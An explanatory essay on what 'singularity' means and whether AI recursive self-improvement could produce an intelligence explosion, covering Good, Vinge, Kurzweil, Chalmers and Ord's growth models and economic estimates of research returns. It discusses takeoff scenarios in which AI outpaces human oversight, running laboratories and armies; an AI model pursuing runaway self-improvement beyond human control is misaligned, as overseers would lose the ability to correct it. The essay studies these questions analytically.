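# Does "singularity" describe AI self-improvement, and should controls come before a rapid takeoff?

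## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a hypothetical turning point in history, usually after the creation of machines more intelligent than people. The name comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows without limit or the known laws break down. Writers who use the term agree on little else about its meaning. Some mean that AI will improve itself until it is far beyond humans. Others mean that nobody can foresee what comes after a certain point, that technology will keep speeding up as it has for centuries, or that something will literally become infinite.

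A person can hold any one of these views and reject the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence. The distinction now matters in practice because heads of AI companies speak of the singularity in the present tense, and their listeners draw conclusions about what governments should do.

### The loop, the explosion and the result

Most versions of the idea start from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at helping to build AI. A program can improve itself without taking part in RSI. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became a far stronger player. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that it did so inside a fixed learning framework that humans had designed. Getting better at Go did not make AlphaZero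 better at building its successor. An AI system that writes software for AI researchers does take part in RSI because it speeds up work on the next system, even if people still do most of that work.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement (RSI) that produces a fast, self-feeding rise in capability to far above human level. Superintelligence would be the result. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a superintelligent system as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a causal chain in which RSI is the mechanism, the intelligence explosion is the process and the singularity is the supposed end state.

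RSI could run for decades without causing an explosion if each round yielded less than the one before. Human researchers could also reach superintelligence by ordinary means, without an explosion. Writers don't all use "singularity" for the same stage of the chain. Chalmers, for example, uses it for the explosion itself.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" to describe human history is second-hand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician, his friend and colleague Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. That sentence is the only record of the conversation, and it doesn't mention machine intelligence. In complex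 analysis, a branch of mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, so the term suggests erratic behavior more than large values. Ulam doesn't indicate whether von Neumann meant it technically.

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism without the word. The argument in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is short enough to set out whole:

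1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, keeps this proviso when quoting the passage. Chalmers and the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, both end the quotation just before it. Without the proviso, the passage reads as a plain promise. Good did not advocate delay, though. His paper opens with the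 sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

Chalmers fills a gap in the third step. A machine better than humans at design can design something better than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed that machine, it can therefore design something better than itself, and so can its successor.

The step from there to "far behind" is the weak point, because a sequence can rise forever and still stay below a fixed limit. Suppose the first successor is 10 percent more intelligent than its parent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good's reasoning requires, yet none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the original machine. An explosion needs gains that hold up from one generation to the next, and the philosopher David Thorstad, among others, doubts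 that they would.

Chalmers also states two assumptions that Good left unstated. One is that intelligence is a single thing that people can measure and compare between systems. The other is that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to make better ones. Chalmers calls the things that could stop them "defeaters" and lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A law against building the next system would be a defeater, so someone can accept the whole argument and still think that governments could prevent its conclusion from coming true.

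### Vinge and the black hole

Vinge wrote in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach "a kind of singularity", a change as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. From then on, people would no longer be able to understand the world. His complaint was partly professional, because a science-fiction writer could no longer set a realistic story more than a century ahead without including a nuclear war to slow things down. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage.

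The comparison draws on two parts of a black hole. The singularity is the point of extreme density at the centre. The Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that "our ability to predict the future would break down" there. The event horizon is the boundary around the singularity. Light cannot escape from inside it, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. Vinge could have used either part to make his point about prediction.

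In the 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge argued that minds greater than human would drive progress faster than people can, and that this progress would include creating still greater minds at shorter intervals. The routes he considered included AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge thought von Neumann had normal technological progress in mind, but wrote of his own view, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity."

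Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. The essay also offers a way to test the prediction by describing what failure would look like: computer hardware would stop improving because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and machines would never "wake up". Vinge gave less thought to political obstacles, and doubted that laws could do more than ensure that someone else developed the technology first.

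### Kurzweil's date

Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership and changed its meaning again. In *The Singularity Is Near* the singularity is a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. The argument rests on long trends. By Kurzweil's estimate the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see on the order of 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. (A rate that doubles every ten years for a century gives about 15,000, so the figure is of the right order.)

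These numbers are large but finite, as Kurzweil acknowledges. In the book, he illustrates a mathematical singularity with the function 1/x, which passes every finite limit as x shrinks towards zero. He then says that technology will not grow without limit in this way. He expects its growth to look almost vertical to unenhanced humans, but writes that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture".

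Kurzweil puts the singularity at 2045. In a Q&A about his book, he says the nonbiological intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, finds it hard to see why he chose that threshold. If the singularity means a profound disruption of human life, his predictions for the early 2030s would already seem to qualify.

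Kurzweil mixes three meanings of the word in the same few answers. The date comes from extrapolating trends. A little earlier, Kurzweil says that machines will redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles until unaided humans cannot follow, which is Good's explosion. Asked why the word is "singularity", Kurzweil cites the event horizon, which is Vinge's point about prediction, but then takes most of it back by noting that physicists know a good deal about black holes without having been inside one. Kurzweil also compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

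### Four claims under one word

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this kind of mixture and sorted singularity talk into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims are that advances in technology lead to further advances, that smarter minds would make the future stranger, and that smarter minds could make themselves even smarter. These three claims support one another.

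The strong claims conflict. Extending today's trends to 2099 means predicting what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible under the strong event-horizon claim. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after those minds arrive, which contradicts the strong explosion claim.

In Yudkowsky's statement of the strong explosion claim, each improvement in intelligence must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each sets off 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in total, counting itself, and the chain dies out. If each sets off 1.1, the chain keeps growing until it reaches some physical limit.

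One illustration of the strong event-horizon claim is that predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves requires playing at its level. But a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still predict with great confidence who will win. Similarly, we may be unable to predict what a superior mind will do next and still know a fair amount about the outcome.

A literal, mathematical sense sits outside the three schools. Chalmers takes it from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky. Computing speed doubles every two years of work, and the workers are AI systems running on the computers in question. So the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years:

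2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

After t years, the speed is 4/(4 − t) times its starting value. This is Kurzweil's 1/x curve, and it reaches infinity at year four. If each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level by then. Chalmers grants that physical limits rule this out, but he still thinks the name "singularity" is "not altogether inappropriate" for a process that only gets very far very quickly.

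That makes four senses in all, and a speaker who relies on one owes different evidence from a speaker who relies on another.

| Sense | What it asserts | Evidence for it | What would refute it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | Some quantity would grow past every finite level before a fixed date | Doubling times that keep shrinking, fast enough that their sum is finite | Doubling times that level off, or a physical ceiling on the quantity | Yudkowsky's 1996 article, since marked obsolete; Chalmers describes this sense but prefers the explosion |
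| Prediction | Beyond some point people cannot forecast what happens | Good forecasters doing steadily worse as AI passes human ability | Forecasts about a world with superhuman AI that keep coming true | Vinge |
| Intelligence-explosion | RSI will run away to superintelligence | Each AI-made improvement setting off more than one further improvement of similar size | AI doing most of the research while the gains from each round shrink | Good; Yudkowsky in 2007; Chalmers, absent defeaters |
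| Accelerating-change | A long, smooth speeding-up of technology will transform human life by a roughly foreseeable date | Exponential trends that hold across many technologies and decades | Trends that flatten, or that break sharply upwards | Kurzweil |

A singularity in the prediction sense can occur without one in the mathematical sense. Suppose AI capability doubles every year. It grows about a thousandfold in ten years but never becomes infinite. Yet if AI systems surpassed the most capable people in the third year and began to run laboratories, companies and armies, nobody at that point could confidently predict what would happen in the sixth year.

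In the reverse case, an imaginary world has no physical limits, and its computing speed follows the 4/(4 − t) curve exactly. The machines only design faster chips and print the digits of pi. Speed passes every finite level within four years, which fully satisfies the mathematical sense. People can still foresee everything of interest, because they know the date of the singularity and the speed at every moment before it, and life outside the computer room goes on as usual. No such world could exist, but the example is coherent, which is enough to show that neither sense implies the other.

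The remaining senses can also apply separately. Chalmers's core sense covers an intelligence explosion "whether or not" anything goes to infinity. Technology could also keep accelerating for another century without any mind becoming greater than a human one. Vinge considered that future and declined to call it a singularity, expecting only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

### Musk's event horizon

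On February 23, 2025, Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." Klainerman quotes this along with a similar statement made in June 2025 by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has also called the singularity "gentle".

Musk's sentence cannot be true in the accelerating-change sense of "singularity". A smooth exponential has no boundary, since every stretch of it has the same shape once the scale is adjusted. The sentence cannot be true in the mathematical sense either, because nothing becomes infinite at an event horizon. Kurzweil makes this point about real black holes, where the horizon has a finite size and the forces are finite anywhere one could measure them.

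An event horizon hides what is inside it and lets nothing back out. If Musk meant only that the future had become hard to see, he was using "singularity" in the prediction sense, and his remark was fairly mild. It could be true even if AI progress stalled the following year. But saying that we are *on* the horizon places us relative to a point of no return. Klainerman reads the metaphor that way and takes the threshold to be a system that can improve itself autonomously. On that reading, Musk was using the intelligence-explosion sense, and his claim is true only if RSI was at or very near the point of sustaining itself in early 2025.

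Klainerman does not believe that AI had reached a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence by October 2026. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks. Some of those changes also make it better at producing later ones, so it meets the definition of recursive self-improvement, but Klainerman sees nothing in it close to such an acceleration.

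## Could AI capability grow without limit by a fixed date?

The most exact of the four claims uses "singularity" in its mathematical sense: some quantity would pass every finite level before a fixed date. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists this among nine meanings of the term and adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. But the equations people use to model self-improving AI often produce this kind of growth.

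In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) works out the conditions for "singular growth", his term for growth that would reach infinity by a fixed date. He concludes that singular growth is much harder to get than recent economic models suggest, while growth that outpaces every exponential but stays finite is fairly easy to get.

### Returns below, at and above one

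Most of these models start from an equation of this form:

rate of change of A = k × A^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability, k sets the pace, and r determines how strongly current capability affects further progress. In economists' versions, r combines the benefit of extra AI researchers with the slowdown from ideas becoming harder to find.

If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which A grows, so A grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed. When r is one half, A grows roughly as the square of time, and when r is zero, A grows linearly because capability contributes nothing to its own improvement. If r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite time.

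Take k = 0.1, r = 2 and a starting level of 1. At first A grows by 0.1 a year. Once A has reached 2, it grows four times as fast, and at 10 it grows a hundred times as fast. The solution is 10/(10 − t), so A is 2 at year 5, 10 at year 9, 100 at year 9.9 and infinite at year 10. The table compares this with slower rules that have the same k and the same start. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

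| Rate of change of A | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 10 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × √A | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 12 |
| 0.1 × A | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 148 |
| 0.1 × A × (1 + log A) | 1.91 | 4.30 | 5.43 | 5.57 | about 10^64 |
| 0.1 × A² | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite | – |

Five years in, the four curves are still close together.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) used trial and error to find when growth becomes infinite by a fixed date. In his model, knowledge makes computers faster and computers produce knowledge. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises as the square of knowledge, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date, which Moravec had not expected. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 2003) covers the cases in between,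 where computing power rises as knowledge to the power r. Bringing r closer to 1 delays the singularity, but it still occurs as long as r is above 1. With a growth constant k of 0.1 and starting knowledge of 1, the singularity comes at year 100 if r is 1.1 and at year 1,000 if r is 1.01.

### Between exponential and infinite

Nothing forces the returns to follow a power of A, so Ord lets the rate of change be any function of A, written f(A). At level A, a small further gain takes a time proportional to 1/f(A). Adding up those times from the starting level all the way to infinity gives the date of the singularity, if there is one:

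time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Growth is singular when this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. He adds that f(A) must always stay above zero, because otherwise A would stall.

If capability A starts at 1 and grows by 0.1 × A² per year, the first tenfold rise takes nine years, the next 0.9 years and the next 0.09. These times add up to ten years, so A grows without limit as year ten approaches. If growth is 0.1 × A per year instead, every tenfold rise takes 23 years, and A is still finite at any date, however late.

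In the case with the logarithm, 0.1 × A × (1 + log A), the first tenfold rise in capability takes about 12 years, the next three take 5.3, 3.4 and 2.6 years, and the hundredth takes about five weeks. Growth therefore outpaces every exponential. But the times shrink only about as fast as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and that series has no finite sum. (1/3 and 1/4 together exceed one half, as do the next four terms together, and then the next eight.) Capability therefore becomes extremely large but is finite at every date. The same holds for the simpler rule A log A, provided A starts above 1. If the logarithm is squared, capability again reaches infinity by a fixed date.

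Ord suggests one way AI research could follow such a rule. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each researcher's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ord later found that Kurzweil had argued for the same form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Kurzweil reasoned that doubling the number of internet users doubles the people served but adds much less to the value each of them gets. He thought powers above 1 were hard to justify, because he could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that the computing capacity of the whole universe is finite, at about 10^90 calculations per second.

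Sandberg points out a weakness in how Kurzweil's model avoids infinity. The model assumes that computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate, regardless of what happens to knowledge. If better technology also made the economy richer, and so paid for more computing, the model would again produce a singularity. Kurzweil's doubt about infinite growth is reasonable as a claim about the physical world, but the equations alone don't support it.

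### Improvement in generations

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, as though a slightly better AI system could instantly begin improving its successor. Ord's main objection is that each round of improvement takes time. He compares the process to the howl of feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length, which a listener barely notices. In AI development, a step can last months or years. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time from one AI system to the improved successor it helps to build.

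If the generation time is fixed, singular growth is impossible. Suppose each generation adds the square of its own capability, which in a continuous model would make capability infinite in finite time. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. But only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. Ord gets the same result from a smooth equation with a fixed delay, so it doesn't depend on growth happening in discrete steps.

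Singular growth therefore needs generation times that shrink towards zero. By Ord's theorem, capability that improves in generations reaches infinity by a fixed date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability rises without bound over the generations.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and capability is still finite then. If capability has a ceiling, no number of generations will raise it above that ceiling. So the generation times must have a finite total, and capability must rise without bound. If both conditions hold and the generation times add up to four years, then for any level of capability, some generation exceeds it. That generation arrives before year four, because the generations after it also take time and must finish within the four years. Capability therefore passes every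 level before year four.

Ord calls the requirement that generation times have a finite sum the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. If it fails, there is no singularity, however much capability each generation adds. Suppose generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, while each generation multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability grows extremely fast, but it stays finite at every date because the times have no finite sum. Now suppose the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to capability. These times add up to about 100.6 years, but the shrinking gains have no finite total, so capability reaches infinity in about a century.

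### Solomonoff's shrinking generations

In Chalmers's example, AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on, so each generation takes half as long as the last. The generation lengths, in years, form the series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which meets both conditions. Ord traces the idea to *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), and retells it in this simple form. Speed is 2 times its starting value at year 2, 4 times at year 3, 8 times at year 3.5 and 16 times at year 3.75. At the end of each generation, the time left until year 4 equals the length of that generation, so there is always room for another one half as long.

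In Solomonoff's own model, the cost of computing halves every four years while human scientists do the work, and every two years once AI has doubled the effective size of the computer-science community. The date of his "infinity point" depends on how much people spend on adding AI researchers. If a year's spending would buy, at starting prices, the equivalent of the whole human computer-science community, the infinity point comes after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it comes after 11.1 years, and with a hundredth after 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount.

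He did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and that "infinity is a bit high". But he expected growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years.

AI capability could grow without limit by a fixed date even if generation times don't halve each time. Ord credits Moravec with noticing that it is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes six months and the one after that under three months, and all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

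Doubling times are a poor substitute for generation times. Suppose every generation takes one year, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling times in those four years are then 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Adding these as if each year contained only one doubling, and continuing the series, would wrongly predict infinite capability at month 24. The second year actually contains two doublings, the third four and the fourth eight, so capability after four years is 32,768 times its starting level. If the pattern continues, capability remains finite at any later date because each generation still takes a year.

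### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the first and largest stage of a model's training takes months. An AI system can take just seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools. But a scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and Ord expects the gains from redesigning it to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

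To see how much difference a minimum time per generation makes, suppose the first four AI generations take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, every later one also takes 3 months, and each generation doubles capability.

| Month | Capability with the floor | Capability if generation times keep halving |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | 32 | infinite |
| 60 | 512 | – |
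| 120 | about 537 million | – |

The two processes are identical for almost four years. Three months later, the process without a floor is infinite and the one with a floor is at 32. From then on, the process with the floor grows exponentially, 16-fold every year. In Ord's sketch of an explosion, exponential growth like this follows a period of rising growth rates and precedes a final plateau.

The theorem proves that any minimum generation time, however short, rules out singular growth. Ord's claim that real generation times have a minimum is a judgement, though one that is hard to dispute. In practice, the length of that minimum matters much more than its existence. If each generation took one day and doubled capability, capability would rise by a factor of about 10^110 in a year, so it would hit some other limit well before the year ended.

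A model with a singularity can be useful even if the singularity never comes. Ord points out that such a curve might fit only briefly and still cover a vast range of capability. Sandberg notes that the equations of gravity also contain singularities. Physicists still use those equations and take the infinities as a sign of where the equations stop applying.

### The choice of measure

So far A has been "some measure of AI capability", and sometimes the choice of measure doesn't affect whether there is a singularity. Chess strength, for example, is usually given in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78 percent a year. Both descriptions are correct, because Elo is a logarithm of the odds. Taking logarithms can therefore turn super-exponential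 growth into something slower, but it cannot remove a singularity, since the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

Other changes of measure do remove the infinity. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. An AI system that gets 90 percent of its tasks right fails once every ten tasks on average. At 99 percent it fails once every 100 tasks, at 99.9 percent once every 1,000, and at 100 percent it never fails. If accuracy reached 100 percent on some date, the mean time between failures would become infinite on that date, but the only change would be that the system had stopped making mistakes on those tasks.

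Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole had an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remains when the coordinates change.

The same caution applies to the time horizon, one of the most quoted measures of AI progress. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines it as the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a system completes about half the time. METR's longest tasks take 16 hours, and it warns against using the current version of the measure to estimate horizons beyond that. Ord argues that even if the tasks could be made endlessly longer, an infinite horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at this kind of computer work. The system might still be unable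 to learn continually, or might need far more examples than a person does. Time horizons could therefore head for infinity without a singularity in intelligence.

### What a finite record can show

Even with a good measure of capability and years of clean data, a laboratory could not tell whether growth was singular. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and the Zeno condition depends on every future generation time, but the data cover only the levels and generations already reached.

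Moravec's formula shows how little such data can reveal. With k at 0.1 and a starting value of 1, growth never reaches a singularity if r = 1, but reaches one in year 1,000 if r = 1.01. After ten years the two curves stand at 2.72 and 2.73, a difference too small for any present measure of AI capability to detect. After fifty years they stand at 148 and 169.

Larger effects can also mislead. Ord imagines a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, but it would still be finite at every future date, even though its early growth looks like the start of a singularity. Weak returns today also don't rule out singular growth later, because f(A) could steepen at levels nobody has reached, for instance once AI took over the last step of research that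 people still did.

World population is a real case, and its date has just passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of population from the time of Christ onwards. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by Brad Willms, explains that their best fit had an r of about 2 in the equation used here, so the curve went to infinity at a fixed date, which they announced as Friday, November 13, 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that the day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way. Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that, on the curve, it would have been doubling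 every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The forecast did well for a surprisingly long time. Willms finds population slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, and Shendruk says the formula held until the 1990s. Sandberg dates the departure to around 1970. These dates are compatible because the growth rate began to fall first, while total population still matched the curve for some twenty years afterward. Sandberg also describes an amended model that removes the singularity by allowing for the time human reproduction takes, in effect setting a minimum generation time.

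A long record may also fit more than one kind of curve. The economist Robin Hanson, in work that Sandberg summarises, found that three successive exponentials fit two million years of world output better than a single curve with a singularity. On his fit, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. By contrast, Gerald Hawkins used only five data points to derive a date of about 2053 from the shrinking intervals between great shifts in human thought.

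Measurement is still useful. Ord counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against. He would also use data on how the returns are changing and on how far and how fast generation times can fall, and he suggests that leading laboratories report those times. A shrinking generation time is informative because people can investigate what sets it. If training the next model takes three months, engineers can list what fills those months and say which parts could get shorter.

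### Fast without a singularity

Ord warns that progress could be very fast even without singular growth. Suppose AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve. There would be no singularity, and if human-only progress had been exponential, there would be no super-exponential growth. But the world would still get ten years of progress every year, so safety researchers, company boards and legislatures would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

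In 1985, Solomonoff illustrated the hundredfold case by asking readers to imagine all the advances of the previous hundred years, including relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers, arriving in a single year. He observed that people had had decades to work out how best to use nuclear energy and had not done very well.

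## Would AI research keep speeding itself up?

An intelligence explosion requires each gain in AI capability to make the next one come sooner, though it doesn't require infinite growth. An AI system can get better at its work without meeting that condition. In their survey of self-improving agents, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed procedure can keep producing better agents while the ability to find further improvements stays the same.

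Economists have long studied a version of this problem: whether research can keep up its pace once the easy discoveries are gone.

### More researchers, harder problems

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces ideas. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant that sets the pace, it is:

rate of change of A = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour. If A doubles, developers need half as much compute (computing power) to reach the same capability.

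The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. In practice, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which lowers λ. At 0.7, doubling their number raises output by 62 percent. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a human team of fixed size raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, that percentage shrinks as A grows. At 0.5, it falls by 29 percent each time A doubles.

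Now let AI systems do all the research. The amount of AI labour is compute times efficiency, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If compute stays fixed, L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

rate of change of A = A^λ × A^(1 − β) = A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation from the previous section, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up if r is above 1, that is, if λ is larger than β. The extra AI researchers then more than make up for the harder problems.

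With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes 13 percent less time than the one before. With β at 0.9, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15 percent longer. Suppose the first doubling takes six months in both cases:

| Doubling of efficiency | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.9 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth | 1.7 months | 20.9 months |
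| All ten together | 35 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient, and they take only ten years even in the slowing case. So a value of r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration but not large change.

### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but researchers can estimate their ratio from historical data. When research labour and efficiency both grow at steady rates, λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. So λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research labour doubles.

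Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use this ratio in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They also call it r, so I will call it "the research return" to distinguish it from 1 + λ − β. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. In the two examples above, the research return is 1.4 and 0.78. Eth and Davidson compared the pace of AI software progress with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software was probably improving faster, which puts the research return above 1.

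Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, worked out a figure step by step:

1. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers.
2. Better training also produces more capable models, which they count as doubling the return, to 2.8.
3. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning, raise it to about 4.
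4. If compute for experiments stops growing, it falls to about 3.
5. Researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas that each new scale of hardware opens up, which lowers it to 1.7.
6. Returns worsen as software approaches its limits, which leaves 1.2.

The result depends heavily on the second step. Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2 because small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, 1.7 gives a final figure of about 1.0, and 2.5 gives about 1.5. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the final figure and put the probability that progress would at first accelerate at about 60 percent. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that their estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models also ranged from below 1 to above it,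 and warned that the underlying measures of research input and output were poor.

Software need not clear the threshold alone for growth to accelerate. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that speed one another up. Suppose a 1 percent rise in the level of either software or hardware adds 0.6 percent to its own yearly gains and 0.5 percent to the other's. Neither sector would accelerate alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both rise by 1 percent, the yearly gains in each rise by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense within six years. Ord's objection about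 generation time applies to that infinity, though not necessarily to the rapid growth before it.

These calculations mostly concern a time when AI does all the work in at least one field. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether today's partial automation is already enough for acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. They put the research return at about 1, so acceleration requires those seven points to triple research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point.

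Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent. They base this on reports from Anthropic staff of a fourfold gain in productivity after models had advanced 16 points. They think fourfold is probably too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

The 15 percent threshold is uncertain because it is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, and the same paper lists another estimate of tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and nothing else changed, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

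### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers also need compute to train models and test their ideas. If compute stays fixed while AI labour multiplies, experiments could become the bottleneck. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a laboratory can replace compute with labour. If the elasticity is above 1, designing experiments well can largely replace running more of them. If it is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing.

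The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour grows and compute does not. The two inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | about 330 | no limit |

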